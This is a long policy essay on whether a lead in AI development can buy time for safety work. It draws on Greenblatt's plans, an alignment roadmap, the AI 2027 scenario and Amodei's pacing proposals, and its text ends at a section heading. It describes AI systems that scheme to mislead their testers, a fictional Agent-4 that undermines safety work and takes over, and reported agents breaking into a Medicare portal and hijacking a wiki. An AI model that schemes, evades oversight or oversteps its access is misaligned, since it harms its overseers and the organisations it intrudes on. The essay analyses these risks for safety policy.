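Soviet spies obtained details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals model weights needs only chips to run them, so a single theft could end an AI lead much more suddenly than espionage ended the nuclear one. The nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, about seven times the average American lead over Chinese models.

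Progress in AI is also harder to detect than progress in nuclear weapons. An American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test within days, but nothing similar would reveal that a developer's AI had begun to improve itself. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Rivals are therefore more likely to be surprised, and harder to reassure when nothing is happening.

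Rendall and colleagues consider the loss of human control the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. Atomic bombs, for example, stayed under their owners' control. The risk of losing control of AI gives a follower a reason to fear the leader's project even if it trusts the leader's intentions, and gives the leader a reason to fear its own project.

The American government owned every bomb in its stockpile and could offer to give them up, as Baruch proposed, whereas the lead in AI belongs to several competing companies. A president who wanted to make a similar offer would first need the power to bind those companies. They also sell access to their models and run them in data centres that ordinary businesses depend on, so a foreign government that sabotaged one dangerous project might also shut down hospitals, banks and shops that used the same data centre.

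## How much time does safety need, and can a lead buy it?

A leader that fears losing control of its own AI can treat its lead as a safety margin. If its newest system behaves dangerously, the leader can stop to find and fix the fault before anyone overtakes it, whereas a developer level with its rivals would fall behind by doing the same. This argument appeals both to people who want AI development to slow down and to people who want the leader to speed up now so that it has more time to fix problems later.

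Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument widely known in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the most dangerous period to begin when AI took over AI research. He argued that if the United States entered that period two years ahead of China, it could give up part of its lead to do extra alignment work, but that a two-month lead would leave no time for this. He therefore wanted American developers to secure their secrets and the country to build up its lead beforehand.

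The Institute for Progress now makes a more cautious version of the case. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China partly "to buy more time to manage risks". They wouldn't use the lead to slow down yet. The government would first set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would consider moving people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, society's defences and the spread of existing AI. Even then, they aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

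In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues that pushing AI forward too fast could cause a catastrophe, and going too slowly could let someone less cautious cause it. Careful developers therefore need AI strong enough to contain the systems of careless ones. On this view, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest careless rival. A company two months ahead of an equally careful competitor and eight months ahead of a reckless one has closer to eight months for safety work, provided the careful competitor stays careful once it is in front.

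### Plans that range from ten years to none

Karnofsky's argument doesn't include an estimate of how many months a careful developer needs. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave times for five situations that differ in how much political will there is to reduce the risk. The table is based on Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*.

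| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, from its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly unwilling | Almost none, but some computing power |
| E | Nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the plans differ in more than time. A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also be more competent and less secretive, so the figures don't measure how much risk each extra month removes.

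Current leads are shorter than many of the times in this table. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company acting alone can count on at most the lower part of Plan C's range. The upper part is close to the American lead over China, which a company could use only if its American competitors slowed too. Plan B needs more time than most estimates of the American lead, so the US government would first have to lengthen that lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than even Plan C's minimum of two months.

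*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A in detail. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The extra time comes from the agreement and doesn't depend on anyone's lead. Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim was to replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. According to a discussion of *AI 2040*, many people would have access to roughly human-level AI for much of that decade and could study it.

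A ten-year delay secured by treaty could also end early. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the scenario's team estimates about a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade before 2040, and about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would build AI as good as the top human experts by then without anyone noticing. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that complete halts would also collapse eventually, and that the danger from secret projects would grow every year. Another commenter thinks Plan A fails because nobody could control millions of expert-level AIs for that long, whatever the regulations.

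Plan C is the one that bears most directly on a company with a temporary lead. Greenblatt and a colleague have drafted a roadmap for it, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. The roadmap assumes a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead and takes it through four stages:

1. The company prepares until AI roughly triples the labour that goes into AI research.
2. It keeps developing, but guards against AI that deceives it and gets as much safety work as it can out of its models.
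3. It pauses once its AI is capable enough to run both AI research and safety research. Most of the lead goes here.
4. It hands over. AI does virtually all the work on its own successors and makes the strategic decisions.

In the last stage, the company hands control to AI systems it has tested, even though safety work is meant to prevent people from losing control. Greenblatt and his colleague argue that this planned handover is safer than a gradual one nobody chose, because AI at this level would work so much faster than people that human managers would lose track of events anyway. The company also has to reserve part of its lead, because the AIs that take over will need time to proceed carefully. A company that is seven months ahead and reserves two months has five left for the pause.

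The drafters don't claim that this would be enough. They say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely result of Plan C, and that the company would have to accept substantial risks because its rivals create risks of their own.

### What work would fill the time?

thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026) quotes a wish list from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic. With slower development, he would like much better tools for interpreting what happens inside models, stronger ways to control them, and a science of how their behaviour develops. He would put large amounts of AI labour into alignment research and investigate individual incidents in depth. He also wants independent auditors who have had plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies, and better national defences against biological attack.

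A company can do some of this during a pause of a few weeks, if its researchers are ready to start. Other items depend on people outside the company and can't go much faster than those people learn. Auditors, for example, improve over many rounds of auditing. Technology for checking how another country uses its chips is at an even earlier stage. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on it. If that work has not begun by the time a leader stops, a lead of a few months won't be long enough to complete it.

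The roadmap also sets an order for the alignment work. Researchers first try to rule out scheming, in which an AI deliberately misleads the people testing it, because a scheming model could pass any test they set. They then build tests of how the AI behaves on the work it will do after the handover, including research that is hard to check. After that, they train the AI to do better on those tests, keeping some out of training to see whether it has improved or has just learned to pass the tests it trained on.

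Ruling out scheming is probably the least predictable step. A scheming AI would try not to be caught, so researchers may have no confirmed example to study. They can deliberately build models with similar faults and test which methods find or remove those faults, but the results may not carry over to a model that became deceptive on its own. More computing power lets a team run more of these experiments at once, but the team still has to judge when to trust the results.

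The times in the published plans are based mostly on how large a lead might be, or on how much political will there might be to create one. None is an estimate of how long safety work takes.

### The decision in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known account of a leading AI developer deciding whether to use its lead to make time for safety. The developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By autumn 2027, AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and a Chinese rival is a few months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is undermining their safety work. A small committee of executives and officials has to choose between continuing to use Agent-4 and slowing down, and the scenario has an ending for each choice.

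In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 wins back the company's trust and designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. The AIs eventually take over and kill nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. It brings in outside alignment researchers, and the US government gives it much of its American competitors' computing power. By the spring of 2028, OpenBrain is still ahead of China and has a system far more capable than Agent-4 that does what its overseers want.

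Both endings assume that alignment takes months. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls that Agent-4 does ten years' worth of work in about two months to align Agent-5 to itself, a 60-fold speed-up. In the slowdown ending, people and AIs they trust more need about half a year. Survival therefore depends on who directs the alignment research, and OpenBrain's lead is just long enough for people to regain control of it. If the work had taken them three years, the slowdown would have used up the lead and left the Chinese developer in front, facing the same alignment problem.

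OpenBrain also doesn't pay the full price of slowing down, since its competitors' computers help it regain speed. No company could arrange that alone.

thezvi calls the slowdown ending a "hail mary pass", the desperate long throw that a losing American football team tries at the end of a game. In his reading, its writers made things turn out well to show that success was possible in theory, while the race ending was what they expected. The same group's recommended plan now asks for a decade. So the scenario explains clearly how a lead of a few months could matter, but is weak evidence that a few months would be enough.

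### Spend the time now or save it?

Under the roadmap, a leader saves its lead until AI can do most of the safety work. A month's pause then yields more research than a month's pause today, and the researchers can study systems closer to the ones they fear. Years earlier, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, listed the same idea in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) among the reasons people gave her for not slowing AI down. They suggested that the best strategy might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do safety work.

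The weakness of this strategy is that the time may not be there when the leader wants it, or the leader may not want it when the moment comes. If the same lead could be spent either now or later, saving it is better when

speed-up of safety work × chance the lead survives × chance the leader then spends it > 1

If AI will triple the speed of safety research by the time of the later pause, saving the lead for that pause is better when there is more than a one-in-three chance that the lead both survives and is used for safety research. If the lead has a 60 percent chance of surviving and the leader has a 50 percent chance of using it as promised, the combined chance is 30 percent, and the leader should spend the time on safety now. If people still have to check much of the AI's work, research might go only one and a half times as fast overall, and the combined chance would have to exceed two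 in three.

These conditions are hard to meet with a lead as short-lived as those between American companies. They are easier to meet with the national lead, which has varied in size but lasted for years.

Some early safety work makes a later pause more productive, a benefit the formula leaves out. A team that has already built its tests and trained its auditors can start using a five-month pause on the first day. This is a good reason for the leader to put staff and computing power into safety early, even if it saves its big pause for later. Doing so also uses up less of the lead than a full stop would.

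Stopping early also guards against missing the right moment to stop. In the roadmap's terms, Anthropic's delay came early, since METR found that AI was still mostly assisting the company's researchers. But if progress speeds up sharply, a company could pass its intended stopping point before its evaluators have finished testing the previous model. The roadmap predicts roughly this outcome, with companies scaling past the relevant thresholds without ever making a deliberate decision.

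Samuel Hammond, who writes on technology policy, thinks the months between model releases have so far protected everyone by accident. As thezvi quotes him, they gave researchers time to probe each model and others time to strengthen their defences. Once AI does the research, he expects jumps that used to take three to six months to come at least every 24 hours, and he wants developers to agree on artificial buffers between them. At that rate, a leader that saved six weeks for one pause would have to choose which of dozens of jumps to use it on. Hammond also extrapolated from release dates to a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, which looks far too fast, given that releases in the autumn of 2026 were still weeks or months apart. His case for several short stops depends only on progress becoming faster than testing, not on that date.

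Under the roadmap, a company would stop before the planned threshold if it had an unusually large lead or could not keep its AI under control until then. It would also slow down early if security was so poor that China's progress came mostly from leaked American work, because the leader would then give up little by slowing. A company might continue past the threshold if it could still control smarter models and they sped up the research. The drafters doubt that smarter models would speed it up, because they expect people's ability to understand the results to be the limit by then.

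### Does building the margin use it up?

A developer that presses ahead to gain time later also brings the dangerous period closer. Suppose a company would reach dangerous capabilities in 24 months, two months before its nearest rival. If it presses, it gets there in 18 months, and the rival, which copies some of its methods, gets there in 22. Its lead grows from two months to four. But the company has given up six months of ordinary safety work to gain two months with nearly dangerous systems, so pressing helps only if a month of safety work at the end is worth more than three earlier months. The threefold speed-up in the earlier example would therefore only about break even, before counting the chance that the leader never stops.

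Defenders of frontier safety work reply that one company has little effect on the overall pace when several others are racing anyway, and that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring dangerous AI forward by as many months. Both points are reasonable for a mid-ranked company but harder to accept from the leader, because followers learn most from whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself says that being ahead accelerates the field.

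A leader can avoid much of this problem by lengthening its lead without moving faster. Better security and defences against distillation slow rivals without changing the date of the leader's own next model. Grace likewise suggests that laboratories choose policies that slow other laboratories, such as publishing less of the research that helps them. The safety-margin argument therefore supports consolidating a lead more clearly than it supports pressing one.

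### Would the leader really stop?

A pause would be most useful just when continuing would be most profitable. The roadmap assumes leaders who will accept very costly delays, and even they have a bias towards proceeding. According to the roadmap, it is close to impossible for a company to put everything into safety and let competitors overtake it, because chief executives will push to stay ahead.

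People who know the companies disagree about why they keep going. Hammond describes developers who feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky, speaking to Wiblin (2025), rejected the common version of this view, in which everyone in the industry wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, a longer lead would not make every leader stop, because some would not want to.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, also denies that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argued in August 2026 that the situation had become so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to do capability research at a frontier laboratory, and that one person or company stopping would make it easier for others to stop. thezvi did not yet agree, though he had become much less sure over the previous two weeks. Irving's argument applies to any developer if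 the danger is great enough, whether or not that developer has a lead. But a leader could act on it more easily, because a leader loses less by stopping first.

As a remedy, Grace suggests that laboratories write down specific precautions for well-defined future situations, as geneticists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference when they agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. A company that has publicly stated its threshold will find it harder to explain crossing it.

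If the leader will not stop, others can still do some of the safety work. *Ten people on the inside* advises responsible companies that are behind an irresponsible leader to concentrate on safety research the leader could adopt, even if that means doing less to make their own systems safer. It also favours developing techniques now that a company could use on a very small budget. This work doesn't require a lead, so it is a sensible hedge for anyone who doubts that a lead would be used for safety.

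### How much time is enough?

Nobody knows how much time safety needs, and some people conclude that a few months are pointless. Grace thinks this is part of a bad habit of treating any force that isn't zero as unlimited. People count a delay that can't last forever as no delay, and a rule that won't stop every dangerous project as worthless. But she says outcomes often depend on finite amounts. A leading developer doesn't need to know the total time required to see that it might find a fault in another month.

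Her point holds if each month reduces the risk a little. It is weaker if alignment requires a long project that is useless until it is finished. A seven-month lead would be enough for a problem that takes six months to solve, but it would cover only about 6 percent of the time needed for one that takes ten years. People who believe in short pauses tend to expect a series of ordinary engineering fixes, while those who favor a decade-long slowdown put more weight on the possibility that today's methods will fail altogether.

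A developer could also pause until it has a safety case, meaning a documented argument that its system is safe enough. thezvi favours this option, which comes from a list by the AI Futures Project. The developer wouldn't have to guess in advance how many months it needs. But if it is relying on a lead for that time and rivals catch up before the safety case is ready, it has to choose between proceeding without one and letting them pass.

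### What if a careless rival gets there anyway?

Pausing during a lead delays the danger from the leader's own systems, but a rival that never stops will reach the same point some months later. The pause reduces overall risk only if it also changes what the rival builds or what the rival can do with it.

The simplest way is to give competitors the safety methods. According to the roadmap, they will adopt the methods if these don't make AI much slower or more expensive. Otherwise, companies that are racing hard will leave them out, and the leader will have to stay ahead, get regulators to require the methods, or stop its competitors by force or sabotage. A leader should therefore care about how much its safety methods add to the time and expense of AI, as well as whether they work. A fast, inexpensive method that is somewhat less reliable could do more good than a slow or expensive one that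 only the leader uses.

Grace disputes the assumption that the rival will inevitably continue. She lists valuable technologies that people slowed or avoided because of safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive and she knows of no international agreement forbidding it. She also objects that people willing to attempt the enormous task of aligning a superintelligence often dismiss coordination as too hard without showing that it is any harder.

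AI is a difficult case for her argument because each step towards the dangerous version already earns money, whereas few companies ever had customers for human cloning, and because the danger is still in dispute. Her comparison is stronger if the leader uses its pause to settle that dispute. A rival that believes an unaligned superintelligence would destroy its maker has no reason to build one, whatever its values. The roadmap therefore lists demonstrations of risk as a way to gain time, along with better technology for verifying an agreement. If such demonstrations persuaded governments, a company with only a few months for safety work could gain the years that Plan A or Plan B would provide.

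## Can the leader slow down and stay ahead?

The usual objection to slowing American AI development is that China would keep going and take the lead. President Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason and has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). He also called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*). David Sacks, who put the American lead at six to nine months, said that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*).

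American technology companies have used the same argument against regulation for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The companies stand to gain from lighter rules, which is a good reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

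Whether the leader can slow down and stay ahead depends largely on how much it slows down. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that means losing 2 percent of American compute, the Institute for Progress's relation between compute and lead implies that the lead would shrink by about three days. Lawfare likewise calls it a fallacy that the United States can't safely regulate AI because China won't. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a weak objection to ordinary safety rules, but a much stronger one to slowing all American frontier development well below its maximum speed.

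### What Amodei asks for

Amodei accepts part of the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

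He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, including an exemption from antitrust law.
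3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with China and other authoritarian governments.

The third step has several levels of ambition, which according to Kumari start with a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI and go on to testing for acute risks, a global standards body and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a broad agreement to slow AI much harder, because a country could gain so much by breaking it. He wants any deal either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that breaking it wouldn't give a country an existential military advantage.

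Until there is such a deal, Amodei thinks the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian quotes his warning that if they slow by more than the lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his reasons for fearing this: Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if they avoided those, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" through chip controls, limits on China's use of foreign data centres, and better protection of model weights, which he believes could widen it over the next three to five years.

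*Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the second step into an outline for American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed unacceptable risk. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. Except for safety work, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. Finally, an agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on compute but does not say where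 to set them.

He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, since his answer would show whether he opposes a pause because of his fear of China or his hopes for AI.

Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) attacks Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would add 84 days.

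The legally required wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would total 12 to 18 months over six generations, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. But the total delay grows with the number of generations, so the rule would slow American companies most when AI was improving fastest. Amodei intends this, and compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

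The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the measures against China delay it by more months than the slowdown delays American companies. Amodei's proposals don't specify how long either delay would be. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

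### How much of the lead would a slowdown use up?

A simple calculation, which does not come from any published analysis, shows what matters most:

lead lost = months of slowing × cut in the leader's speed × share of the follower's progress that is independent of the leader

Suppose the leader works at half speed for 12 months and so makes six months of its usual progress. If the follower's pace is unaffected, the follower makes 12 months of progress and the leader loses six months of its lead. If half the follower's progress depends on the leader, that portion also slows to half speed. The follower then makes nine months of progress, and the leader loses three months of its lead. The table applies the formula to a lead of seven months.

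| Leader's speed for 12 months | Lead left if the follower is unaffected | Lead left if half its progress depends on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 4 months | 5½ months |
| Half | 1 month | 4 months |
| Stopped | None: follower is 5 months ahead | 1 month |

The calculation assumes that both sides moved at the same pace before the slowdown, that the follower keeps its chips, and that neither side's research begins to accelerate by itself. It also assumes that all the leading American developers slow down. If only one did, Chinese developers would copy the others.

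The assumption that half of China's progress depends on the United States is a reasoned guess. If Chinese developers do research at about half the American speed and still keep pace, copying must supply roughly the other half of their progress. If the speed difference has been smaller, they depend less on American work.

The follower could keep learning from models the leader had already released, so it would not slow down at once. If it began to slow only after six months, a year at half speed would shorten the leader's lead by four and a half months, to two and a half. But a follower that has nearly caught up has less left to copy, so the last months of a lead may be harder to close than the first. For this sort of reason, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. He doubts that China would push the frontier very far if it got there.

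The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be hard to gain this way. To gain one year, the leader would have to work at half speed for two, making 12 months less progress than it otherwise would. A follower unaffected by the slowdown would then be five months ahead. If half the follower's progress depended on the leader, the leader would still be one month ahead. Even on this more favourable assumption, gaining two years would use up 12 months of lead, so the United States would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

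### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk applies the same idea to two policies and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. It takes this as a reason to believe the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

#### Limits on compute or automated research

The first policy limits what companies put into their research, either compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. According to ChinaTalk, this would give up "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it. Because a lead depends on the ratio of the leader's compute to its rival's, even a large cut in compute shortens the lead by fewer months than one might expect.

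IFP's relation implies that if the top American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose roughly three months, or about half of the 6.5-month lead that IFP thinks remains after distillation. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose roughly all of it. The loss would build up gradually as the companies trained new models with less compute, and it would be smaller if the cuts left Chinese developers with fewer advances to copy. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore looks right for cuts of up to about half, but not for much deeper ones.

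The effect of a limit on automated research is harder to estimate. If a rule removed all of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, the company would slow to about half its present speed, and a year at that speed would shorten its lead by three to six months. Amodei's waiting period would remove much less of the speed-up, since it restricts only the newest model, and only temporarily. Chinese companies also use American models in their research, but a rule that binds American companies wouldn't stop them from doing so.

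ChinaTalk considers the objection that Chinese developers are more efficient, which would make them less dependent on American progress. It cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better methods faster. American developers can run more experiments, and they also learn from Chinese discoveries. A more important caveat is that the effect of an American slowdown on China changes over time. If American efforts to block distillation succeed, the gap will grow, but a later American slowdown will also slow China less, because Chinese developers will already be relying more on their own work.

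#### Longer holds before release

Under the second policy, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. It expects the true gap to stay the same or widen, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

ChinaTalk estimates that the United States has a nine-month lead, of which seven months show in release dates. If US developers held finished models for another six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the true lead would still be nine months, but the lead by release date would fall to one. If the delay also slowed Chinese developers by six months, the lead by release date would return to seven months and the true lead would grow to 15. Officials in Washington would see the shorter release-date lead in public rankings immediately,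 while any slowing of Chinese progress would take months to show. The policy could therefore look like a defeat and lose political support even if it had not reduced actual US capability.

The delay would also cost American companies revenue. ChinaTalk thinks the lost sales wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers. Some probably would. Kumari cites data from the measurement company Larridin showing that several Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Customers who need the hardest 25 percent would wait for the delayed American model or use an older one, but others could switch to a Chinese model. If the delay lasted long enough to reduce what American companies could spend on chips, it would eventually shrink the true lead too.

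Holding models back from public release for longer gives companies time to prevent misuse by customers, but it does little about the danger that worries Amodei most. Agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, and a rule about public release would not have stopped them. ChinaTalk notes that governments could combine longer holds with limits on research.

### Parrack's case that America can afford it

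Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it without too much harm to its national security. He has in mind a cap on the compute that companies use for research, while they keep deploying AI as widely as before. He gives three reasons for thinking the country can do this.

He first suggests that a steadier pace might not slow companies down at all, because they would have fewer accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. Its agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents.

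The argument works for a small reduction in speed. A company that loses three months a year to setbacks makes as much progress as one that works at three-quarters speed and has none. The argument would justify half speed only if setbacks took up six months a year and the slower pace prevented all of them. OpenAI's bad summer is only one case, and slower companies have accidents too.

The second reason is security. Parrack thinks a slower pace would give companies time to protect their model weights and research secrets from China. This is a good argument for giving up part of a lead that is otherwise easy to steal. But it depends on the companies using the time to improve security, since slowing research doesn't by itself protect the weights they already have.

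Parrack puts most weight on compute. With nine times as much as China, the United States could match Chinese research using a small part of its total, or pull ahead by using twice as much on research as China. Either way, the rest would be available for safety and deployment. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. If the United States also uses half a unit for research, it has 8.5 left for running AI, or 17 times China's remaining half. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies in its economy, military and cyber defences.

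The ratio of 17 depends on American companies together spending no more on research than China does. If each of four competing companies matched the whole Chinese effort, they would use two units, and the ratio would fall to 14. That advantage is still very large and would survive almost any slowdown in research.

The claim that twice China's research compute would keep America ahead is weaker. Parrack reasons from speed, and twice the compute should make research about 1.4 times as fast. But by IFP's relation, a two-to-one ratio adds only a little over three months to the lead, and distillation alone removes more than six. On that estimate, the American lead in models would disappear unless companies first stopped most of the distillation. The measured gap between American and Chinese models supports this more cautious view, since it has stayed small even though American developers have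 far more than twice China's compute.

#### What if China pools its compute?

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. The first is that China concentrates its compute in one project while American companies remain divided. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats this as the central question, arguing that national compute totals matter less than whether China can give one developer enough to match American capabilities. It found that China had enough chips to match a leading American training run of the time, about 100,000 processors, and might keep up as runs grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But if the trend continues, one frontier model will require millions by 2030.

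Suppose again that the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and that the leading American company controls a fifth of the American total, or 1.8 units. If China put two-thirds of its compute into one project, the American company would still have 2.7 times as much. If the company then moved half its compute to safety, it would have 1.35 times as much left for other research, which would make that research only about 16 percent faster than China's. If China instead pooled all its compute, the company would have slightly less left than the Chinese project.

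The US government could pool American compute too, but it would need legal authority or the consent of the companies, which would resist giving their chips to a competitor. Pooling would also hurt Chinese businesses, which could no longer use the chips assigned to the national project. Still, the nine-to-one compute ratio would keep the US ahead while it slows down only if the government could direct a good part of American compute when necessary. This is the most serious of the three objections, because China could pool its compute without breaking any export rule.

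#### What if export controls fail?

Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because smugglers get around them. If China tripled its compute, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall from nine to three. By IFP's relation, that would shorten the US lead by about five months, nearly as much as if the United States moved at half speed for a year while China kept its pace. The two losses together would put China ahead.

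Export controls on chips could fail whether or not American companies slowed down, and developing AI faster would not recover the chips China had gained. But a slower leader would have a smaller lead when the controls failed. The sensible response is to make the slowdown depend on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, so that companies speed up again if China gains too many chips. New data centres take months to build and fill, which gives some warning, although intelligence agencies might miss smuggled chips or rented computing time.

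Congress could also tighten the controls first. According to thezvi, Amodei supports the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised locations. American Action Forum lists a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, among those meant to preserve the American advantage. That bill concerns rented computing power, the largest gap in the present rules.

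#### What if the lead disappears by accident?

A seven-month lead would shrink to between one and four months after a year at half speed. The error in measuring the lead is about that large, so the United States could fall behind without knowing it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

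A country that took this seriously would keep part of its lead in reserve. If it had a seven-month lead and decided never to let its estimated lead fall below four months, it could give up three months. It could then develop AI at half speed for six months if Chinese progress were independent of American progress, or for a year if half of Chinese progress depended on American work.

If an American developer miscalculated and fell two months behind China, doing research 1.9 times as fast would let it catch up in a little over two months. But the American lead hasn't grown as that speed advantage would predict, so nobody should count on recovering that quickly. And if AI could do research without people by then, the leading country would be extending its lead at an increasing rate. Accidentally losing the lead is therefore a bearable risk while AI improves steadily, but a far more serious one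 as AI gets close to doing research without people, which is also when a slowdown would be most valuable for safety.

### How the proposal looks from China

Chinese commentators have read Amodei's plan as a way to contain China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper also charged that the plan was meant to preserve American hegemony in advanced technology and exclude China from AI governance.

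Amodei's own words give this reading some support. He asks China to join an agreement in the third step, and until then wants to deny it chips to make the American lead as large as possible. But containment doesn't explain the rest of the plan. Embedded evaluators, waiting periods and thresholds would bind only American and allied companies, and an American government that only wanted to hold China back would have no reason to adopt them. *Part 2* also praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

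Beijing's beliefs still matter because the calculation above depends on how China reacts. Bauschard points out that China could see a very large American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. China could also see a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls as its last good chance to catch up.

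The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one outcome, called "Subversion", is that the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the other outcomes, both sides pause, both race, or both would like to pause but fear that the other won't. According to the newspaper, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not in response to a smaller supply of chips. The newspaper faults Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

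That criticism is fair if the aim is to make China want to slow down, but chip controls are meant to ensure that a sprint would fail. A leader could pursue both aims, but the more it restricts chips, the harder it becomes to persuade the follower that the danger is real and not a pretext. Sharing evidence of accidents would be a good place to start, because the leader would give up little of its advantage.

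### Why a company has less room than a country

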